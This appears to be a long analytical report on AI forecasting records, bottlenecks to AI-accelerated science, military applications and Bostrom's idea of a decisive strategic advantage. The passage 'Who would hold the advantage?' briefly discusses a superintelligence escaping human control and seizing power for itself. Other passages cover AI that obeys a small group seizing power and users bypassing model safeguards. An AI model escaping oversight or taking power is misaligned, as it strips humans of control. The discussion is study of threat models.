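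Lifland and colleagues list weaknesses in their own update. They wrote it quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors, although they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Staff may exaggerate their productivity gains. The simple methods leave out the further speed-up that automation would bring, which would make their dates too late. Most seriously, the model had not predicted such fast progress. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The February date therefore comes from simulations that Lifland and colleagues had recently considered very unlikely. When the outcome is that far from the forecast, the model's structure may be wrong, and changing its parameter values won't fix that. They looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

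Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though some moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting and should have learned most of this months earlier from what the labs were saying. Tadepalli, whose objections to the cause of the speed-up also apply here, does not expect superintelligence in 2027.

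### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared recent forecasts, including his own mistaken ones, with events in October 2026. The table combines his figures with LEAP's. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The time horizon in the table uses the stricter standard of 80 percent success.

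| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will solve an open problem of Millennium Prize class | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32 percent (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23 percent (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median LEAP expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
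| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4 percent (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was further off than his. He blames his own misses on two errors. First, AI had started improving faster in 2024, but he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20, so a benchmark can look out of reach until shortly before models master it.

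Nearly everyone misjudged the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81 percent or more, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less. Todd gave 7 percent by the end of 2027. In November 2025, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, a Metaculus page set up by isinlor (2020), showed a median date of September 2031 for the next solution by a human or machine. The median for an AI working alone was June 2035.

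One reason may be that forecasters like to start from base rates, or how often something has happened before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* cites the obvious one here, that people had solved one of the seven problems. At one solution in about 25 years, the chance of another by 2030 is under 20 percent, whether or not AI contributes. But that rate describes a few human specialists, so it is weak evidence about 10,000 agents working on one problem at the same time.

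Some of these misses are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they seem. In July 2025, traders on the play-money market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31 percent, and events with that chance happen about a third of the time. The Metaculus question on AI working alone was a poor test of the crowd, since only 20 people had answered it. It also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so a forecaster might have expected the proof in 2030 and the paper years later. The misses in mathematics are closer to one surprise than two, because a model that can solve Millennium Prize problems will also do well on FrontierMath.

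### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger tracks eleven of the boldest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had bet Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that it would soon write 90 percent of code, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Because the site selects predictions for their boldness, its 20 percent success rate is weak evidence of how accurate careful forecasters are.

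The verdict on the ledger's oldest forecast depends on how it is graded. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The forecast was graded on employment, and the number of American radiologists grew by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes the advice, but it doesn't settle whether software could read scans more accurately than radiologists by 2021.

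*AI 2027* also overestimated the pace of progress at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by the end of 2025 measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75 percent in July 2026. Second Thoughts, a blog critical of the scenario, noted that by the authors' own scoring, AI had sped up research by only 17 percent as much as predicted, and that benchmarks and data centres accounted for most of the higher overall average. This shortfall matters a great deal because research speed drives the scenario. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Todd's figures support this. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. If METR is right about Anthropic, the research speed-up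 is also ahead of the scenario, by about five months.

titotal, a physicist who blogs about forecasting, had already criticized the group's models. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes titotal's complaint that the original model had neither a strong conceptual justification nor a successful test against existing data, along with advice to make plans that would still work if the expected date were badly wrong. The group replied that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely. Its record since then supports some of titotal's complaint, since its central dates moved several years later and then most of the way back within twelve months.

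Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also pushed back its forecast for full automation of AI research, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Such forecasts respond strongly to the latest few months of progress, and the November 2026 forecasts followed the fastest few months so far.

Todd concludes that the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who had read "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months" would have done well. Multiplying Amodei's June forecast of one to two years by the same factor of one to three would put powerful AI between mid-2027 and mid-2032. But the rule comes from forecasts about the near future, and Sarma and colleagues caution that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events.

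### What the record says about science as a whole

Most of the forecasts that underestimated how fast AI would improve were about tasks that a computer can grade. It is unclear whether people are also underestimating AI in chemistry or medicine, because hardly any forecasts in those fields have been settled.

One reason to think they are is that the errors had a general cause. Forecasters expected the faster trend after 2024 to fade, but it didn't. Cotra's model misjudged how quickly algorithms improve, which affects everything AI does. Todd had also expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights, but in mathematics that gap turned out to be small. People had cited this supposed gap as a reason to doubt that AI would do original work in any science. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which depends on customers finding the models useful,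 so the errors weren't confined to tests.

Forecasts about slower-moving parts of the world, however, have held up. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists failed even though AI has plenty of data in that field and radiologists' work can be checked, if slowly. A researcher whose forecast for mathematics was 28 years too late could still be right about how long it takes to learn which drugs work.

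LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on whichever occupation is hardest for AI. Even if LEAP's experts are right about 2050, AI could surpass the best scientists in most fields many years earlier, which is all that premise 1 requires.

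## What would slow science down even with superhuman AI researchers

AI that surpassed the best scientists in most fields would speed up new technology only where a shortage of good scientists holds it back. Much of research is waiting for cells to grow, for a factory to deliver a part or for an official to approve a trial. Premise 2, that superhuman AI would produce technology much faster than people do, therefore depends on how much of the work in each science is thinking rather than waiting.

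### Five limits on a very intelligent researcher

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei approaches the problem as an economist would. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he asks what science would run out of if intelligence were plentiful. He lists five limits:

1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last.
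2. Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results to choose between them. Cleverer physicists might not do much better until someone built a bigger accelerator.
3. Inherent complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only three days.
4. Human institutions. The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei thinks that regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
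5. Physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei expects AI to eventually find ways around most of these limits, except the laws of physics. For example, it might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what biologists now have to learn from live animals.

His best-known conclusion is that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks more talent could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have been made sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s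 but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. We can easily spot the neglected idea from the 1980s that became CRISPR, but nobody has counted the neglected ideas that would have led nowhere, and an AI would have had to test many of those too.

Amodei is open to the idea that AI could deliver 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one. The difference comes from experiments that have to be done in sequence. If a century of biology includes a chain of 40 two-month experiments, each designed from the result of the one before, the chain takes almost seven years even if all the thinking is instant. But any number of separate chains can run at the same time.

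### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. It applies equally well to a research project. If a share *f* of the project's time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
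|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60 percent | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI does its share of the work 100 times faster, speeding it up further adds very little unless that share is nearly all of the work. Raising the share from 60 to 90 percent nearly quadruples the overall speedup.

For a single project to go ten times faster, AI would have to speed up the steps that take up at least 90 percent of its time. Amodei's forecast for biology doesn't require this, because it concerns how many discoveries a field makes, and a field can run more projects at once. If a field ran ten times as many projects and each took as long as before, it would make about ten times as many discoveries a year, but the first results would arrive no sooner.

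### A drug's path from idea to approval

Developing a drug usually starts with a protein that seems to cause a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on it, try the molecule on cells and animals, and then begin trials in people. A regulator reviews the results. According to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026), the trials take about a decade and cost more than $1 billion on average, and about 90 percent of drugs never get through them.

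Suppose that five of the fifteen years it takes to develop a drug come before the trials. If AI did that early work 100 times faster, the whole process would still take about ten years, making it only 1.5 times faster. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) similarly argues that faster discovery does little to shorten the work of proving that a medicine helps real patients, who differ in age, genes, diet and other illnesses. Faster discovery will also send the American regulator, the FDA, many more candidates, along with pressure from companies to accept shorter trials or, in some cases, to waive the usual trials of whether a drug works.

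Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. The average new cancer drug adds a few months of life, and detecting a benefit that small takes a huge trial. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

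But the COVID-19 vaccines were unusually quick to test, because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could compare infections in the two groups within months. For a drug meant to prevent dementia, they would have to wait years for enough people in the untreated group to fall ill, however well the drug worked. Trials also need many patients to detect rare side effects and a long time to detect delayed ones.

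Developers could save time by testing many drugs at once. If each drug has a 10 percent chance of success, a company testing them one after another may wait decades for one that works, while twenty tested together have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one. This assumes that the drugs fail for unrelated reasons. Twenty molecules based on the same mistaken theory of a disease would probably all fail. AI seems to have helped drug development only a little so far. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group judged AI's net effect to be positive but modest, assuming that AI-discovered drugs do no better than others in the final stage of trials.

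### When output depends on the slowest task

Economists call tasks like these trials *weak links*. A rocket without an engine doesn't fly, however good its other parts are. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies this idea to research by combining tasks with a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smallest number. The harmonic mean of 1 and 1 is 1. If one of the two rises to infinity, the mean rises only to 2.

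About a third of research and development spending goes on machines, materials, buildings and other things besides people. In Jones's model, making that third infinitely productive would speed up progress by only 2.25 times. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over roughly half of the tasks that human researchers now do, however good it was at them. Jones bases his use of a harmonic mean in the model on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But that study looked at how differences between team members affected a team's results, and its findings may not apply when machines replace some of the team.

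Jones's model can also give larger gains than Amdahl's law, because a laboratory can move people to the tasks that remain. Suppose AI does 60 percent of the work instantly and at no cost. The project then takes 40 percent as long, which is 2.5 times faster. If all the staff move to the remaining work and that makes it go 2.5 times faster, the whole project goes 6.25 times faster. Extra staff can help prepare samples or recruit patients, but they can't shorten a five-year follow-up.

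In the talk *AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), Benjamin Jones notes that computing per dollar has grown by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while economy-wide productivity has only tripled. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet he doubts that economics advances ten times faster than it did before computers. He expects AlphaFold to help cancer research but not to speed it up tenfold, because many experimental steps remain after a protein's shape is known.

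Those machines could do only a few kinds of task, whereas the AI that premise 2 describes could take over one task after another. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) provides some evidence that this difference matters. It estimates that if American businesses had kept improving their machines but had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth since then. The figure is uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. In their model of the future, growth speeds up slowly for decades and explodes only if machines take over the last tasks that need people.

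*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes weak links. But people who accept that weak links exist can still disagree about how long they last. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), for example, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and mainly for that reason forecasts much faster growth. In science, the corresponding disagreement is about whether AI will learn to run laboratories.

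### Ideas get harder to find

Easier discoveries tend to come first in other fields, as they do in AI research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the number of researchers in various industries with the progress they made, and found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A later study, cited by the blog Nintil, found a similar pattern outside the United States.

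This decline would slow a short burst of progress less than one might expect from the 18-fold rise. Chip density doubled roughly every two years, so the rise was spread over a little more than twenty doublings, each needing about 15 percent more research than the one before. If AI multiplied the research effort by ten and held it there, the first doubling would take about ten weeks. Sixteen doublings would take about 11 years, compared with 32 at the historical pace, and by then progress would have slowed almost to its old speed. Chip density would have risen 65,000-fold, though physical limits may rule that out.

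Superhuman researchers could therefore still achieve a great deal in their first decade as ideas get harder to find, but it would be difficult to sustain the faster pace without continually adding more or better AI. The calculation also assumes that ten times the effort produces ten times the progress at first, which is unlikely where experiments hold up the work.

### The pace of human and organisational change

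New technology has little effect until people reorganise their work around it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

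Kapoor and colleagues reject both the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the view that existing institutions are fixed and technology must fit around them. In their example, someone claims that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. They think the sceptic is right but should also ask what prevents companies from testing drugs in simulation, and how regulators could work differently.

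Kapoor and colleagues cite the prediction of a compressed century as an example of the first view, which they say often ignores such obstacles. That is unfair to Amodei's essay, which discusses trials and regulation at length. He and Kapoor's group disagree mainly about how quickly institutions can change. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, because human failings and legal constraints are harder to overcome than Amodei thinks.

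The emergency approval of a few vaccines shows that institutions can move quickly when a government makes something its top priority. It is weaker evidence about how they would handle thousands of new products needing approval at once. A government that feared falling behind a rival might well give weapons research the same priority. It could waive its procurement and safety rules, but finding out whether a submarine's hull cracks after a thousand dives would still take time.

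People might also remain a bottleneck within research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. If this gap lasts, people will have to judge which results deserve an expensive experiment, and they can read only a limited number of papers.

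### Ways round the bottlenecks

A superhuman researcher would also work on the bottlenecks, and several ways to speed them up or get round them already exist. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply to Amodei on the forum LessWrong, questions whether anyone could be confident that there are none.

**Better experimental design** can save many tests. Suppose a chemist has 1,024 compounds and knows that exactly one of them kills a certain bacterium. The chemist gives each compound a different ten-digit binary number. For each of the ten positions, the chemist mixes all the compounds with a 1 in that position and tests the mixture. Writing 1 for each mixture that kills the bacterium and 0 for each that doesn't gives the number of the compound that works. As long as the compounds don't interfere with one another, ten tests, all run at the same time, replace about a thousand. Real problems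 are messier, but an AI that learned more from each round of experiments would need fewer rounds.

**Robot laboratories** can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a person with a 40-hour job. They would save the most time on experiments that sit idle until somebody starts the next step, and the least on those where cells take a week to grow. Somebody also has to build them, although Amodei points out that an AI could tell human technicians what to do instead.

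**Simulation** can replace some experiments. It works best where scientists know the underlying laws, as they do for electronic circuits and much of the air flow around a wing. Nobody has equations that predict how a new drug will affect a whole human body, so a simulation would have to learn from data that may not exist yet. AlphaFold succeeded partly because experimenters had spent decades measuring the shapes of proteins.

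Researchers can also replace a slow measurement with a fast one. Amodei suggests that research on ageing may most need reliable biomarkers, signs in the body that show how fast a person is ageing. With these, a trial might take months instead of decades. But researchers would first have to show that the biomarker predicts how long people live, which could take decades unless they could do it with stored samples from old studies.

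These methods make Amodei's tenfold speed-up more plausible for the early stages of biology than for finished treatments. They reduce the number of experiments that must run in sequence and the idle time between them, but the remaining experiments still take as long as the cells, materials or patients require.

### Which military fields have the fewest bottlenecks?

Benjamin Jones expects superintelligence to speed up progress most in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is mental, and much less in fields that rely heavily on experiments. By that standard, cyber operations have the fewest bottlenecks of any military field. An AI can look for a flaw in a program, write code to exploit it and test that code on a copy of the program, all on a computer. Codebreaking, intelligence analysis and operational planning are similar, though answers are harder to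 check in the last two.

The next group is weapons that engineers can change through software or rebuild within days. Engineers can send a drone a new navigation program overnight, fly it the next morning and correct the mistakes by evening. Jamming an enemy's radio signals also depends heavily on software. An AI could run many rounds of tests on either in a month, although exercises only partly show how an enemy will respond.

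Submarines, missiles and aircraft take many more physical steps to develop. AI could quickly produce better designs, but engineers would have to test new materials, build prototypes and try them at sea or in the air. Factories would then have to produce enough of the weapons to matter. If those steps took eight years, a country with a two-year lead in AI would still be six years from finishing when its rival could start work on an equally good design.

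Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may also speed up its risks, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. For example, an attacker may need to break only one part of a country's financial system to stop it from working. AI that is superhuman at software could therefore help a state damage its rivals years before it helps that state build better ships or cure more diseases.

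Defenders could use similar AI to find the same flaws first. Fixing the flaws often takes longer than finding them, because an organisation has to test each fix and install it on thousands of machines, some of which it can't switch off. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, so a rival whose organisations are slow to install fixes could remain exposed to AI-designed attacks even after its own AI had found the flaws.

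## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A state whose AI could break into any rival's computers would have a large advantage, but whether it would be decisive depends on the definition. The argument that the first builder gains a decisive advantage takes the term from Bostrom, who sets a much higher standard than winning a war.

### Bostrom's definition and argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". He thinks the holder might then form a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can ward off any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic,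 or a superintelligent machine that mostly left people alone. Any of these could solve problems that a divided world can't, such as arms races. But if a singleton turned bad, no other state could overtake it or take in its refugees.

Bostrom's argument that AI could produce a singleton starts with the speed of the "takeoff", his term for the rise from human-level to strongly superhuman AI. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before any other begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none far ahead.

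Between these extremes, a modest lead might be enough. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with the second project six months behind the first. After nine months, the leading AI does most of the work of improving itself, and by month 12 it is strongly superintelligent. The second project doesn't reach the self-improving stage until month 15. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a chance to disable the competing project and make its own control permanent.

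The rival in this example stays six months behind, but the gap in capability grows as progress speeds up. A six-month lead would make the leader's system twice as capable as the rival's if AI doubled in capability every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. The example also assumes that a superintelligence could disable a rival's project within months, which is easier to imagine with hacking than with a new fleet.

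### Lesser kinds of advantage

| Kind of advantage | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Win customers or experience early, while later entrants can still compete | A company that opens a new market |
| Temporary monopoly | Use a technology that nobody else has yet | British government cryptographers, who knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography several years before academics published them |
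| Economic dominance | Outproduce and outspend every rival | The United States just after the Second World War, at least in manufacturing |
| Decisive military advantage | Defeat or disarm any rival state at acceptable cost | Perhaps the United States in the late 1940s |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Achieve complete world domination | None so far |

A state that had disarmed all its rivals would still have to stop them from rearming, which might mean policing much of the world. Mateusz also describes smaller advantages that would not be decisive. The United States might become able to defeat all its main rivals together in a war, but only with sizeable losses. Or it might get better terms in negotiations without being able to dictate them.

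Domination can also be harder than destruction. Russia and the United States can each destroy much of the world, but neither dominates it. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may require safety from both existing and future attacks.

Supporters of the argument don't always claim as much as Bostrom's definition requires. Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, in *Situational Awareness*, predicts a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term. But an alliance could be strong enough to defeat any attacker without being able to rule the attacker's country, so evidence of military superiority doesn't establish a decisive strategic advantage.

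### A threshold or a gap?

The claim that superintelligence would be decisive can mean two things. On the *threshold reading*, a certain level of AI is decisive no matter what rivals have. On the *gap reading*, whether AI is decisive depends only on how far the leader is ahead of its rivals.

Supporters of the threshold reading usually mean that a state with superintelligence could dominate states without it. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's view that whoever controls superintelligence could probably "seize control from pre-superintelligence forces". They also quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, which compares a nation in "sole possession" of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Taken literally, the threshold reading fails as soon as two states reach the threshold, because each would then be able to dominate the other. The EA Forum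 entry makes the dependence on rivals explicit by noting that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

A more plausible version of the threshold reading is that the first state to reach a certain level can stop everyone else from reaching it. That takes time. Suppose the leader needs *c* months to turn its AI into usable power. Its rival reaches the same level of AI *d* months after the leader and needs another *r* months to build a defence. The leader can act before the defence is ready only if

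c < d + r

Suppose a rival is 12 months behind the leader and then needs three months to prepare a defence, so the defence is ready in 15 months. If the leader needs 18 months to build weapons that could disarm the rival, the defence is ready three months before the weapons. If the leader needs only six months, the defence comes nine months too late.

The threshold reading is roughly right if *c* is close to zero, because then even a lead of a few days could be enough. *c* could well be small if the leader would win through cyberattacks, which an AI could prepare entirely on computers, but it is probably measured in years if winning would take new submarines or missile defences.

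Resisting may also be easier than dominating. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that there may be no absolute level at which an AI becomes dominant, and that rivals need only enough technology to block the leader. If a weaker AI is good enough for defence, *r* could even be negative. Wu thinks the power to resist usually takes less time to gain than the power to dominate. One important exception is the Cold War, when engineers found it much easier to build missiles that could destroy a city than defences that could reliably protect one.

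The two readings support different policies. A government might accept almost any risk to be first by a week if all that matters is crossing a threshold first. If the size of the lead matters, being a week ahead gives little advantage, and the country that comes second may lose nothing important.

### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom gives several reasons why a government with a decisive advantage might not use it. A state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion. People have moral limits, and they hesitate to do something irreversible that nobody has tried before. People seizing power together also have to trust one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, 35 of the 60 could then do the same to the remaining 25, so each of the 60 has reason to fear being among the losers next time.

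The damage and expense of war are another reason for restraint, but they shrink as the advantage grows. Bostrom imagines a nation so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. Its leaders would find a first strike much more tempting than a nuclear war. A large enough lead therefore makes a nation more willing to use its advantage, as well as more able to.

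Mateusz gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have only stone-age technology and have violently resisted outsiders' attempts to make contact. The Indian armed forces could easily occupy the island, but the example shows that even a huge technological advantage may not get the stronger side what it wants by means it considers morally acceptable. Mateusz concedes that industrialised countries also have little to gain there.

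The holder could also bargain instead of fighting. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's proposal that, once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. The adversaries would get a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology. The offer depends on the rival believing it has lost, and the leader would find that hard to prove without revealing what its AI can do.

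### Who would hold the advantage?

The people who build a technology do not necessarily control it. Bostrom notes that the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators. The military controlled the project, and an elected government controlled the military.

Superhuman AI might not give anyone a decisive advantage if many people controlled it. Katja Grace points out that all the copies of an AI could together be more capable than the rest of humanity, yet work for different people with different goals. A lab that sells access to its best model spreads the capability among its customers, although it can usually cut them off.

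A company acting alone would need a very large lead. In Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano estimated in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader replied that a project might need to overcome only the world's armies. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to let it steal everyone else's.

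A small group trying to take power from inside a government or lab normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. Bostrom suggests that the parts of an AI system could be perfectly loyal to the whole. If such a system obeyed a few people, they would need far fewer human accomplices. AI could therefore make it easier for them to take over their own country, even if its lead over rival countries was modest.

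The AI could also take the advantage for itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy. If the superintelligence escaped human control, "it might itself become the hierarch". Even without a decisive strategic advantage, an AI could cause a catastrophe by destroying civilisation and being destroyed in the process.

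### A government takes charge of a company's lead

In June 2026, the United States government showed how much power it has over a leading lab. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

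The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the order's most likely legal basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately impose licensing requirements on a company. The department had often used this power to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

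In late June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. The broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

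Critics objected to how the government had used its power, but took for granted that it had that power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary because officials had set no thresholds in advance for what made a model too dangerous. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's August framework is voluntary "in name only".

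The government blocked access to the models but didn't take over them or Anthropic's research, and Anthropic kept the weights. The company had resisted the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the government could stop Anthropic from selling a model more easily than it could make the company build what the military wanted. Officials also knew about Fable before its launch because Anthropic had worked with them to test the model's safeguards. If a lab kept its best system secret, officials might not know there was anything to control, so early access for government testers is important.

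### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union in August 1949. Bostrom writes that during those four years the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to achieve one. It could have built as many bombs as possible, then threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival nuclear programme and carried out the threat if necessary.

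The second alternative in Bostrom's statement matters because the early American arsenal was small. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and its bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defences. A commenter in Grace's reading group points out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and guesses that Stalin would have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. In May 1949, a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the country surrender.

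American leaders also tried to use their position peacefully. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have given up its monopoly and placed nuclear technology under an international agency, where no veto could protect a great power that broke the rules. Stalin rejected the plan because, as Dialogue Review explains, America's allies could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

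The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to go further, though scholars disagree about how far. Perkins (1994) distinguishes calling for war outright from calling for it only if the Soviet Union refused certain terms. Russell hoped the threat of war would make Moscow accept world government or international control of atomic energy. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues he aimed to prevent a war. But when a BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (The Spectator, 1996). Blitz thinks Russell's later statements misdescribed his original position. In either case, his plan required the Soviet Union to believe it would lose a war, and a few dozen bombs might not have convinced Stalin.

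The nuclear monopoly brought the United States great influence, and then an arms race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) describes the Cuban Missile Crisis as one result. The case supports the view that a decisive advantage depends on the size of the gap between the leader and its rivals, because even a revolutionary weapon was not decisive while the United States had few bombs and the Soviet Union had a huge army.

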